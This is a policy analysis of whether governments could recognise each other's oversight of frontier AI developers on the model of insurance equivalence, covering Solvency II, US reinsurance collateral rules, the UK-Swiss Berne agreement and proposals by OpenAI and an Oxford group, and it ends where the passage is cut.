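# Cross-border recognition of frontier AI oversight on the model of insurance equivalence

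## Background: who oversees frontier AI, and what recognition means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, make these models and usually release each new one in many countries at about the same time. Each of those countries may want to test the model, read the developer's documentation and supervise the company afterwards. Cross-border recognition avoids some of that repetition by having one government accept, for a stated purpose, oversight that another government has already carried out. Insurance supervisors have done this for years. They adopted recognition because they had to deal with firms that sell in many countries and have their head office in one. Frontier AI developers are also firms of this kind, but few people who write about AI policy have explicitly proposed copying the insurance model.

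Repetition is a burden on developers. White & Case's *AI Watch* points out that AI laws differ in their definitions, legal form and overall approach. Several also apply to companies outside the country that passed them, so a business may end up working to the strictest definition everywhere. The opposite problem is that a country can come to depend on a model that nobody has checked on its behalf. Harriet Rees, chief information officer of the British bank Starling and the UK government's AI "champion" for financial services, said that British banks rely on American models and assume that the developers have done their due diligence, but "we've not done that independent assessment", the trade publication Retail Banker International reported. Recognition could help with both problems, though it would help with the second only if the foreign evidence is reliable enough.

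### Oversight in late 2026

Of the EU, the US federal government and the UK, only the EU has a statute that puts safety duties specifically on developers of frontier models. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risk", must also address risks of large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists these as cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, risks to fundamental rights, models that escape human control, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Most of the large developers show that they comply by following a voluntary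 Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it by May 2026, but Meta had not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and ask more questions of providers that have not signed.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Christoph describes powers that escalate, starting with demands for documents. If the documents do not suffice, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using a programming interface or the source code. If it finds non-compliance or a serious systemic risk, it can require changes and, at the extreme, take the model off the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is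 higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

So far the Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It is less clear how much the Office can find out for itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

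In July 2026 the EU also amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law kept the AI Office's powers over models and expanded its role. The Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (such as a chatbot from the model's own maker), and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. For the systems it supervises, the Office can carry out inspections, make a company's commitments binding and impose penalties for each day of delay, up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. However, its officials may enter only premises "located in the Union". This limits inspections, since most of the developers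 do their main work in the United States. The same law postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as certain uses of biometrics, to December 2027 and August 2028.

The US federal government tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. By June 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The tests concentrate on national security, and their subjects include cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that added a second voluntary channel, under which the government may vet the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release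 (PBS News, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). Officials are to measure models' cyber capabilities by a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. This focus on cyber capabilities is much narrower than the EU's list of systemic risks.

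It is disputed how voluntary the American arrangement is. A clause in the order, quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute by reading the framework, because the administration finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it was still unpublished in mid-October. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so the binding American rules on frontier developers come mainly from states such as California and New York, some of whose laws contain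 equivalence clauses.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but does not apply rules or investigate infringements. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on how AISI and the EU AI Office might work together, reports that AISI had evaluated 16 models by March 2025, when the EU AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations. The UK has so far declined to legislate on AI and leaves existing regulators to apply five principles, each in its own field. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic submit their models to AISI voluntarily. Rees thought AISI was the obvious body to check models for the banks, but a government spokesperson replied that the government was "not exploring expanding its remit into assurance". AI assurance means evidence from tests, audits or supervision that a model or its developer meets stated safety requirements. AISI already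 produces plenty of evidence about models, so the most natural reading is that the government declined to have AISI vouch for them to the people who use them.

These differences make recognition awkward. An EU official who wanted to rely on British work would find test results with no legal finding attached. A British official who wanted to rely on EU work would find legal duties and company documents, but probably not much testing by the Office itself, given the size of the unit. Either might learn most from the American results, since CAISI has agreements with five of the leading developers, but much of that work concerns national security and some is classified.

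### What an insurance supervisor checks, and why

An insurer collects premiums now and promises to pay claims later, sometimes decades later for life insurance and pensions. A reinsurer sells insurance to insurers. For example, a company that insures many houses in one coastal region may pay a reinsurer to cover part of its losses from a severe storm. An insurance group is a parent company together with the insurers and other firms it owns, often in several countries.

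A solvency requirement sets how far an insurer's assets must exceed what it expects to owe. Suppose an insurer expects to pay €100 million in claims next year and holds exactly that amount. It can pay everyone in an average year, but if storms raise claims to €130 million, it fails and leaves €30 million unpaid. The supervisor therefore makes it hold extra capital. The main requirement under Solvency II, the EU's law on the capital, governance and supervision of insurers, aims for enough capital to absorb the losses of all but the worst year in 200. Supervisors also look at how the firm is run, because the reliability of a capital figure depends on the people and models that produce it.

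Customers cannot do this checking themselves. They pay first, cannot see the insurer's books, and discover a shortfall only when they claim, when it is too late to choose another company. An insurer that charges too little will look like a bargain for years. An AI developer's customers are in a somewhat similar position, since a model's dangerous capabilities or hidden faults do not show in ordinary use. The comparison is limited, partly because there is no agreed figure for a model's safety equivalent to an insurer's capital requirement.

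Insurance supervisors face two problems when business crosses borders. First, a German insurer that has passed half its storm risk to a reinsurer in Bermuda depends on that reinsurer to pay its share of claims, but the German supervisor has no authority in Bermuda. Second, if a parent company puts €50 million into a foreign subsidiary, both companies may count the same €50 million as their cushion against losses, and a supervisor who sees only one of them will miss the double counting. In both cases, the supervisor must check the foreign company directly, demand protection such as collateral, or trust the foreign supervisor.

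### Home and host supervisors

A firm's home supervisor is the authority where the firm has its head office. A host supervisor is the authority in any other place where the firm does business. The home supervisor can usually see the whole firm and can summon its directors. The host supervisor answers to the local customers who will lose money if the firm fails. Their interests usually coincide but can conflict in a crisis, when each would like to keep the remaining assets within its reach. Recognition in insurance normally means that the host supervisor relies on the home supervisor.

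In these terms, the United States is the home jurisdiction of the frontier AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and the EU and the UK are their host jurisdictions. The EU is the home jurisdiction of Mistral AI, a French company. Google DeepMind has its head office in London and its parent company in California, so it looks more like part of an insurance group.

An insurer's home supervisor ordinarily has the fullest legal powers over it. For American AI developers, the position is nearly the reverse. The federal authorities at home work largely by voluntary agreement, while the EU, as a host, has a statute, fines and the power to order a model off its market. If the EU relied on the home authority in the usual way, it would be relying on the side with the weaker legal duties. The home authorities do have better access, because they see several developers' models before release and can compare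 them with threat intelligence that a foreign regulator will never read. Whether that access can make up for weaker duties depends a good deal on what the recognition is for.

### From sharing information to mutual recognition

Recognition comes in degrees, and it helps to arrange them by how much of its own judgement an authority hands over.

When authorities only share information, they tell each other what they have found or how they test, and each still makes its own decisions. The international network of AI institutes works at this level. Through it, the EU, the United States, the UK, Japan and others develop shared approaches to evaluation. AISI has gone slightly further by testing models jointly with its counterparts in the United States, Japan and Singapore.

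Acceptance of test results means that an authority relies on another's measurements but draws its own conclusions from them. The standard example is a system for chemicals that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has run since the 1980s. When a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical's safety using agreed methods and quality rules, the other members accept the results. They don't have to repeat the animal experiments, but each can still ban the chemical. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest something close to this for AI when they list mutual recognition of evaluation results among the ways AISI and the AI Office might cooperate. They also suggest that the two bodies agree on who evaluates which systems, and that they work separately when an evaluation needs sensitive information or unusually deep access to a model. The brief lists these ideas in a table without setting out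 a procedure for them, and it does not draw on insurance.

An equivalence determination is one jurisdiction's formal, usually unilateral decision that another's regime achieves comparable results for a stated purpose. In 2015, for example, the European Commission decided that Switzerland's insurance regime was equivalent under Solvency II, which meant that the EU accepted Swiss supervisors' conclusions as well as their data. Such a decision can be limited to one area, such as reinsurance, and the jurisdiction that made it can withdraw it.

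Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each of two jurisdictions accepts the other's rules, supervision or certificates. The EU and the United States signed one for parts of insurance in 2017. Subject to conditions, each side agreed to stop demanding collateral from the other's reinsurers and to leave the worldwide supervision of an insurance group to the group's home authorities. An agreement binds both sides, so leaving it is harder than revoking a unilateral decision. But mutual recognition does not always delegate more oversight than unilateral recognition. A treaty to accept each other's laboratory certificates, for example, delegates less than a unilateral decision to rely on a foreign supervisor for a whole firm.

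Suppose CAISI has tested an American model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If the two sides only shared information, the AI Office would read the report but still run its own tests. If it accepted American test results, it would skip those tests but decide for itself whether the risk is tolerable and the developer's safeguards are adequate. After an equivalence determination, it would treat a developer under satisfactory American supervision as having met some of its European duties. Under mutual recognition, the United States would also commit to doing the same for developers under European supervision, which would matter mainly to companies like Mistral. This example applies the insurance pattern to AI, and neither government has proposed it.

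As of 5 December 2026, no government appears to have formally recognised another's oversight of frontier AI as equivalent. This inference rests on the absence of any announcement, and unpublished understandings may exist, but the circumstances also support it. The UK has no statutory regime for others to recognise. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU was still pressing for a global AI pact in late November and had not won over the Trump administration. The equivalence test in the Digital Omnibus compares the AI Act only with the EU's own product-safety laws. Where one of those laws gives equal or better protection, the Commission may switch off the overlapping AI Act duty. The US framework is unpublished, and Conner lists as an open question whether participating developers may share their models with foreign governments at all. If they may not, European and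 British testers could lose early access to American models and so be unable to check American results they were asked to accept.

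## How insurance supervisors recognise one another's regimes

Under Solvency II, the European Commission can find a foreign insurance regime equivalent to the EU's for one or more of three purposes, each with its own article in the law and its own consequences. There is no general finding of equivalence, so a country can qualify for one purpose and not the others, as the United States has. EIOPA, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, advises the Commission on these findings and publishes the list of countries that have them. The United States uses both its own lists and negotiated agreements, and the UK and Switzerland have gone further with a treaty of mutual recognition.

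### Three purposes under Solvency II

Article 172 concerns reinsurers with their head office outside the EU. In the earlier example, a German insurer has passed half its storm risk to a reinsurer in Bermuda. The insurer wants to count that reinsurance as protection when it works out how much capital it needs. If the reinsurer's home regime is equivalent, the German supervisor must treat the contract "in the same manner" as one with a reinsurer authorised in the EU, according to the article's text in EIOPA's *Equivalence in relation to reinsurance undertakings*. The supervisor also cannot make the reinsurer pledge assets to cover outstanding claims, as the London insurance market Lloyd's explains in *Equivalence under Solvency II*. The insurer still has to judge for itself whether this reinsurer is safe to deal with.

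Article 227 concerns foreign insurers that belong to European groups. Suppose a French group owns a Brazilian insurer that holds €60 million of capital. Brazilian law requires €50 million, but Solvency II would require €80 million for the same business. The French group must show that it has enough capital as a whole, and normally it has to recalculate the subsidiary's position by European rules. This produces a shortfall of €20 million, which the group must cover from elsewhere even though the subsidiary complies fully with local law. Its Brazilian competitors have no such shortfall to cover. If the EU treats Brazil as equivalent for this purpose, the group can use the local figures instead, and the shortfall becomes a surplus of €10 million.

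The group can use local figures only under the deduction and aggregation method, which adds up the separate capital and requirements of each company. Solvency II's default method merges the accounts as if the group were a single insurer, which lowers the total requirement when the risks are unlikely to occur together, as with floods in France and car accidents in Brazil. A group that relies on equivalence loses some of that benefit, so equivalence may not be worth having for some groups. EIOPA has also limited how generous the local figures can be. In a 2015 opinion, it told supervisors to use the highest capital threshold where a foreign regime sets several, such as the four in the American regime.

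Article 260 covers the opposite case, in which a parent company outside the EU owns an insurer inside it. If a Swiss group owns an Italian insurer, for example, someone has to supervise the whole group, partly to catch double counting. Where the home country's group supervision is equivalent, EU member states "shall rely" on it, according to the next article, reproduced in EIOPA's *Parent undertakings outside the Community*. The Italian authority still supervises the Italian company but leaves the worldwide group to the Swiss. Without equivalence, member states must either apply the EU's own group rules or use another approved method, according to EIOPA's *Parent undertakings registered in a third country*. They can, for example, require the group to place its European insurers under an EU holding company, which gives European supervisors a parent company within their jurisdiction.

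Of these, Article 260 fits frontier AI most closely, because the EU hosts American developers whose head offices it cannot inspect. A rule modelled on this article would let the AI Office rely on a home authority for matters that only somebody with access to the whole company can judge, such as the security of model weights or the handling of an incident during training. The Office would keep its powers over what the company does in Europe. The EU has not proposed such a rule. It would need a home authority that supervises the company as a whole, and CAISI's testing agreements do not amount to such supervision.

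### Full, temporary and provisional equivalence

Full equivalence has no end date and is available for all three purposes. Only Switzerland and Bermuda have it, and both have it for all three. The decision on Bermuda excludes captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, and special purpose vehicles. The EU can therefore recognise the part of a regime that covers ordinary commercial insurers without recognising the rest.

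Temporary equivalence was a grade for countries on their way to full equivalence, and it covered reinsurance and group supervision. The country had to commit to adopting an equivalent regime, draw up a work programme, set aside enough resources and report its progress to the Commission every year. The law allowed temporary equivalence only until the end of 2020, with a possible extension of one year. Only Japan received it, for reinsurance, and no country has it now.

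Under Article 227, provisional equivalence covers only the capital of European groups' foreign subsidiaries. It lasts ten years, and the Commission can renew it for further ten-year periods as long as the conditions still hold. The foreign regime must be risk-based, its supervisor must be independent and bound to secrecy, and its law must in principle allow the exchange of confidential information. The article, *Equivalence concerning related third-country insurance and re-insurance undertakings*, requires only that a regime capable of full equivalence "is currently in place or may be adopted", so the country need not promise to adopt one.

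The grade that lasted only a few years required a commitment to reform, but provisional equivalence, which lasts ten, does not. This is probably because the two grades benefit different firms. Provisional equivalence mostly helps European groups compete abroad, and European supervisors still oversee those groups. If the EU had refused it to the United States in 2015, European groups with American subsidiaries would have had to hold more capital. Equivalence for reinsurance is riskier for the EU, because European policyholders then depend on a foreign company whose parent may also be foreign.

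| Purpose | Firm concerned | Full equivalence | Provisional equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinsurance (Article 172) | Reinsurer based outside the EU | Switzerland, Bermuda | Not available |
| Group solvency calculation (Article 227) | Foreign subsidiary of an EU group | Switzerland, Bermuda | Brazil, Japan, Mexico, United States |
| Group supervision (Article 260) | EU insurer with a parent outside the EU | Switzerland, Bermuda | Not available |

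The provisional decisions for the four countries in the table run until 31 December 2035. EIOPA's list also includes Australia and Canada, under a 2015 decision that ran for ten years from January 2016. The Commission's later renewals do not include them, so their status has lapsed unless the Commission has renewed it separately. The UK is in neither the table nor EIOPA's list, although it applied Solvency II as a member state.

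### Who advises, who decides and who can object

The Commission normally first asks EIOPA for advice. For a first assessment, EIOPA examines the foreign regime against published criteria and invites comments on its draft advice. The Commission then drafts a delegated act, which is secondary law that the European Parliament and the Council (the body of member-state governments) have empowered it to adopt. It consults the member states' experts and the public. The Commission makes the decision and does not have to follow EIOPA's advice.

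The most recent case was the *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) …/… on the renewal of the determination* (European Commission, 2025), which concerned Brazil, Japan and Mexico. EIOPA assisted in 2024, national experts discussed the draft in June 2025, and the public consultation drew two contributions, both in favour. The Commission adopted the decision on 17 September 2025, but the Official Journal did not publish it until 23 December. The delay gave the Parliament and the Council time to object. Either can block a delegated act, though neither can amend it. Under the law reproduced in EIOPA's rulebook, either may also revoke at any time the Commission's power to adopt such decisions.

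The foreign government and the companies concerned have no vote on equivalence decisions, which are not purely technical. In *What the EU is doing and why*, which covers equivalence across financial services, the European Commission says it must also keep these decisions compatible with the EU's external policy, including sanctions and the fight against money laundering.

If the Commission has made no decision about a country, European supervisors can assess its regime themselves for group solvency and group supervision. For group solvency, the group's supervisor does this with EIOPA's help, on its own initiative or at the group's request. It must consult the other supervisors, and it may not contradict an earlier decision about the same country unless either side's rules have changed significantly. Supervisors who disagree have three months to take the matter to EIOPA. Article 172, which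 covers reinsurance, has no such fallback, so only the Commission can find a country's regime equivalent for that purpose.

### The American route

In the United States, the states supervise insurers. They coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model laws that take effect only when a state enacts them. One of these, the Credit for Reinsurance Model Law, determines when an insurer may count money due from a reinsurer towards its financial strength. This gives the states influence over foreign reinsurers that they do not license. Ohio, for example, cannot easily give orders to a reinsurer in Munich, but it can refuse to let an Ohio insurer count money due from that reinsurer.

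Suppose storms leave a US insurer owing its policyholders $300 million. It has $320 million in investments, and a European reinsurer owes it another $100 million towards the claims. If the insurer is allowed to count that $100 million as an asset, its assets exceed its liabilities by $120 million. If not, the margin is only $20 million, and its supervisor may have to intervene.

If a reinsurer without an American licence owed an American insurer $100 million, the traditional rule let the insurer count the debt in full only if the reinsurer put up collateral for all of it. The reinsurer could place $100 million in an American trust or pay a bank for a letter of credit, which is the bank's promise to pay on demand. If the bank charged 0.5 percent a year, the letter would cost $500,000 annually for as long as the claims stayed open. European reinsurers disliked having to do this for each American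 client, even when their own finances were sound. But if the reinsurer failed, the collateral let the insurer collect its $100 million in the United States without waiting for a foreign bankruptcy to be settled.

The NAIC began to relax the rule in 2011. Its revised model law let state regulators certify individual reinsurers from "qualified jurisdictions", meaning countries whose supervision the regulators had judged good enough. The collateral then depended on the reinsurer's financial strength and ranged from nothing for the strongest class to 100 percent for the weakest. A European reinsurer in the 20 percent class would have posted $20 million against its debt of $100 million. The first full list of qualified jurisdictions took effect in 2015 and included Bermuda, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Switzerland and the UK. A state regulator may depart from the list but must document its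 reasons.

The 2017 agreement between the EU and the United States removed the remaining collateral requirements for reinsurers that meet its conditions. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the federal government can negotiate such "covered agreements" on insurance if the foreign measures protect consumers to a level "substantially equivalent" to that of state regulation. The states had until September 2022 to change their laws, and the federal government could override any laws that still treated European reinsurers worse than American ones. The NAIC rewrote its model law in 2019, and the states adopted the changes in time. The UK signed a nearly identical agreement with the United States in December 2018 so that British reinsurers would keep these terms when EU rules stopped applying to the UK.

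The NAIC's 2019 revision created a second list, of "reciprocal jurisdictions", whose reinsurers do not have to post collateral. EU countries and the UK are on it because of their covered agreements. Bermuda, Japan and Switzerland have no such agreement, but the NAIC added them from January 2020 after assessing them. To qualify by this route, a country has to give American reinsurers comparable treatment and accept that American authorities supervise American groups. The NAIC therefore makes recognition conditional on reciprocity, which the articles of Solvency II on equivalence do not require.

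After these changes, the European reinsurer in the example does not have to post any collateral against its $100 million. Whatever its country's status, the firm itself must have at least $250 million of capital, meet its home solvency requirement in full, have a record of paying claims promptly and accept the authority of American courts. If it resists a final American judgment, it must post collateral for everything it owes. The new terms cover only contracts made, renewed or amended after the change, and the two companies can still agree on collateral privately.

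The reinsurer saves its $500,000 a year, but the insurer now holds an unsecured claim. If the reinsurer failed and its liquidator could pay only 60 cents on the dollar, the insurer would lose $40 million that the collateral would have covered. The insurer now relies on the European supervisor's work, which is supposed to make such a failure very unlikely, instead of on money within reach of an American court. The AI Office would make a similar trade-off if it stopped running its own tests on a model because another authority had tested it. The Office and the developer would save effort, but the Office would no longer have its own results to use in catching problems the foreign tests had missed.

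The agreement also freed American reinsurers from having to open a local branch in Europe. Together with its terms on collateral and group supervision, this covers much of what equivalence under Articles 172 and 260 would have provided, although the Commission has never found the American regime equivalent for either purpose. The text does not seem to formally require an American authority to supervise each group, but it lets host authorities intervene on a group's capital if that capital is not assessed as a whole at home. The NAIC adopted a group capital calculation in 2020, partly to meet that condition.

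The EU has relied on American insurance supervision without declaring it equivalent, through a negotiation in which each side had something the other wanted. This may be a more realistic precedent for AI than the Swiss and Bermudian decisions. Even without a federal statute to compare with the AI Act, the US government could agree to share test results or grant access in exchange for relief from specific European duties. However, American insurance supervision already had binding state laws and long-established supervisors, which federal oversight of frontier AI lacks.

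### The Berne agreement between the UK and Switzerland

The UK and Switzerland signed the Berne Financial Services Agreement in December 2023, and it came into force on 1 January 2026. It is a full mutual recognition agreement covering asset management, banking, investment services, market infrastructure and insurance. It deals mainly with business between professionals, large companies and wealthy individuals, while ordinary consumers keep the protection of their own country's rules.

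The treaty's insurance chapter gives insurers access to customers, which Solvency II's equivalence rules do not. A British insurer can sell certain kinds of non-life insurance directly to large Swiss companies without a Swiss licence. The chapter does not cover life insurance. Switzerland gained more in banking and investment services, because its firms can serve wealthy clients in the UK from Switzerland. The treaty let the two countries trade access in one sector for access in another, which would be hard to do through unilateral decisions.

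To gain access, a firm must hold a licence at home for the service it sells abroad. Depending on the sector, it may also have to notify the host authority first and tell its clients which country's supervisor oversees it. The home authority carries out most of the supervision, and the two countries' supervisors agree to exchange the information needed for it. The host authority keeps some power to protect its market if a foreign firm causes harm there.

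The treaty also sets out how recognition can end. If one country changes its rules so much that the other no longer thinks the results comparable, the two are to consult before recognition stops. The other country can then withdraw recognition for the sector concerned and keep the rest of the treaty. Either country can also leave the treaty by giving notice. This makes withdrawal slower and more predictable than repeal of an EU equivalence decision, so firms can plan for it, but a host country that has lost confidence in the other's supervision may have to wait longer before it can act.

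The Berne agreement started from favourable conditions, since both countries have large financial centres, experienced supervisors and services to sell. The agreement has been in force for less than a year, so there is little evidence yet of how it works in a serious disagreement.

### What recognition does not give

Equivalence under Solvency II does not let a foreign insurer sell policies to the European public. A Bermudian company needs the same authorisation to offer home insurance to households in Germany as it did before the EU found Bermuda's regime equivalent. In *Ten years of Solvency II equivalence*, Thomadakis, head of research at the European Capital Markets Institute, calls equivalence "a targeted form of regulatory recognition, not a general market-access regime". Thomadakis does not see the small number of countries found equivalent as a failing in itself, because the purpose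 is to avoid duplicated supervision where results are comparable.

Equivalence is not always necessary for trade either, and the UK is the clearest example. Nearly 28 percent of the risks that insurers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) pass on to reinsurers go outside the area (EIOPA, 2025). Of these, the UK takes 42.1 percent, Bermuda 26.5 percent and Switzerland 22.1 percent. The UK therefore takes about 12 percent of all the risks the area's insurers pass on, although the EU does not recognise its regime as equivalent for any purpose. Such decisions can be one-sided, since the UK has recognised the EU's regime as equivalent.

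British reinsurers can do this business partly because Solvency II generally lets a European insurer count a contract with a reinsurer from a non-equivalent country if that reinsurer has a good enough credit rating. The rating is evidence about one company, and it replaces a judgement about the country's whole regime. Some of the business also comes from companies that reorganised after Brexit. Lloyd's, for example, set up an insurer in Brussels that can sell policies in the EU and then passes the risks back to London.

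A lack of equivalence still has costs. A member state may demand a local branch or collateral from a British reinsurer, which it could not demand from a Swiss one, and the insurer that buys the cover may need to hold more capital against it. EIOPA's figures cannot show how much more business London would win without those costs, or that equivalence brought business to Bermuda and Switzerland, which were large reinsurance centres long before 2015. On this point, Thomadakis claims only that equivalence spares insurers needless friction when they use capacity that already exists elsewhere.

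American AI developers are in a similar position to London's reinsurers. They already sell their models in the EU, where the AI Act applies to them with or without recognition. An equivalence decision for AI could spare them some repeated tests, documents and inspections, but it would not open a closed market to them. Its value to them would therefore depend on how burdensome those duties are in practice.

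## The case for recognising a whole foreign regime

Governments that want to check frontier AI have few people who can do it, and they all want to check the same few models. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes twelve specialists a month, or one person-year. If five governments each evaluate the same ten models in a year, the work takes 50 person-years. If one government evaluates each model and the other four accept its conclusions, the total falls to ten. The AI Office's 36 evaluators could then turn to risks that nobody else examines, such as manipulation in the smaller European languages. These figures are invented for illustration.

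Repeating a test has some value. If a test misses a dangerous capability one time in five, a second, fully independent test would cut the chance of missing it to one in 25. In practice, two teams with similar methods will tend to miss the same things, so the second test adds less. A supporter of recognition can reply that the second team would learn more by testing for something else.

Many countries could not run such tests at all. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists uneven governance capacity among four factors that give states reason to cooperate. A country without testers has to rely on somebody else. Formally deciding whom to trust is better than assuming that the developers have done the work, as the British banks Rees described do.

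Sharing test results would bring much of this saving, so supporters have to explain why a host should go further and rely on the regime as a whole. The best reason is that a test measures a model at one moment, while much of the danger depends on how the company behaves before and after. California, for example, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. An authority learns whether a company does these things well by dealing with it for months or years. Twenty host authorities cannot each do that, and they could not learn it from a test report.

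Recognition may also give governments a reason to build better oversight, as it seems to have done in Bermuda. In 2011 EIOPA found Bermuda's insurance regime only partly equivalent to Solvency II, according to the trade-press report *Bermuda faces challenges to Solvency II equivalence*. The Commission asked for an update in 2014, and EIOPA (2015) reviewed the changes to Bermudian legislation. The Commission then found the regime fully equivalent, as Artemis reported in *European Commission finds Bermuda fully equivalent for Solvency II*. Bermuda may have made some of these changes anyway to keep up with global standards, but it sells a great deal of reinsurance to Europe and had an obvious motive to satisfy EIOPA.

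The United States probably would not respond in the same way. Its developers already sell in Europe without recognition, and CSIS describes a federal policy since 2025 of removing AI regulation and opposing state AI laws. The incentive would work better on a smaller country that wants its developers to avoid double supervision and has no settled policy against regulating them.

### The insurance record

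Supporters can point to a review of the first ten years of Solvency II equivalence, in which Thomadakis concludes that the system has achieved its main purpose of reducing duplicated supervision and letting supervisors rely on one another "without lowering the standards of policyholder protection". This matters because more than a third of reinsurance transactions in the European Economic Area involve a third country. European insurers draw on foreign capital and expertise above all for large or concentrated risks.

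Thomadakis recommends gradual improvement over redesign. Equivalence decisions should become more predictable and transparent, and should adapt as international standards and national rules change. The EU should also ensure that a finding of equivalence carries through to its other financial rules, and use lighter forms of recognition where full equivalence is unnecessary or inappropriate. This last recommendation counts against recognising whole regimes as a matter of course, because Thomadakis explicitly rejects "more equivalence as an end in itself".

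Companies that buy insurance also like the system, according to FERMA, which represents corporate risk managers in Europe. Its *Solvency II and the treatment of third country jurisdictions* says that equivalence saves compliance costs, avoids lengthy procedures and increases competition. Risk managers have an interest in cheap cover, but they also need their claims paid, so their support counts for more than the reinsurers'.

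This is decent evidence that recognition can work between experienced supervisors. It is weaker evidence that recognition is safe, because only Switzerland and Bermuda have full equivalence, and ten years is a short time in a business where some claims fall due decades later. Even a perfect record in insurance would not show whether AI regimes are mature enough to be treated the same way.

### Two proposals for AI

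The most developed proposal for relying on foreign AI authorities came from a group that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened when the British government was preparing a frontier AI bill. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argue that the bill had to reach foreign companies, because they make most of the models that could harm people in the UK, but that the government should not assert too much power abroad. A network of evaluators and regulators who give one another assurances about safety would solve this problem, but no state can create one alone.

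They proposed a bill under which the UK would rely on "credible assurances from foreign regulatory authorities" where possible and keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. They suggested applying the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. That wording would cover a dangerous American model even if its developer had no British office, but exclude a foreign system unlikely to cause harm in the UK.

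Suppose an American authority assures the UK that a model cannot give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The British regulator would normally accept this and leave the developer alone. If AISI then found a way round the model's safeguards, the regulator could act at once, without first persuading the Americans to withdraw their assurance. This emergency power limits the harm from misplaced trust, which makes it easier for the regulator to accept American assurances.

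Caputo and colleagues do not present this as a copy of insurance equivalence, and their summary does not say how the UK would decide whether an assurance is credible. The emergency power does not exist, and two years later the UK still has no frontier AI law. In September 2026 the government was still only "exploring" targeted measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists gaps in British oversight, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. If the UK relied on foreign assurances now, it would do so without the emergency power meant to serve as a safeguard.

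OpenAI made a bolder request of California in August 2025, when the state legislature was considering a frontier AI law. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked the state to consider a developer compliant with its requirements if the developer signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI already had an arrangement with CAISI and had announced the week before that it would sign the Code.

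Lehane's best argument was that federal and European bodies can carry out "safety reviews and testing that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. California cannot do this work for biological and cyber risks, and neither can many national governments. When it published the letter, OpenAI (2025) added that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer.

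The weakness of the request is that a developer could qualify just by signing a code or agreement. Under Solvency II, the Commission compares two regimes and then relies on a supervisor who keeps checking the firm. Under Lehane's wording, California would treat a developer as compliant once it signed the Code, and the letter includes no requirement that the developer then follow it. Nor does the letter require the European or federal arrangement to achieve what the state law is meant to achieve. A CAISI agreement to test for national security risks, for example, would not require a company to protect its whistleblowers. The blog post *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025) called the request regulatory arbitrage, or escaping strict rules by choosing laxer ones. That is a harsh reading of OpenAI's motives, but it fairly describes what some developers could have done with the exemption.

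### The American state clauses

Newsom signed the law in September 2025 with a much narrower clause than OpenAI had wanted. The clause is the closest any statute comes to an equivalence determination for frontier AI, and New York and Illinois have since adopted versions of it. Each lets a developer meet state duties by following a federal rule that the state has found good enough.

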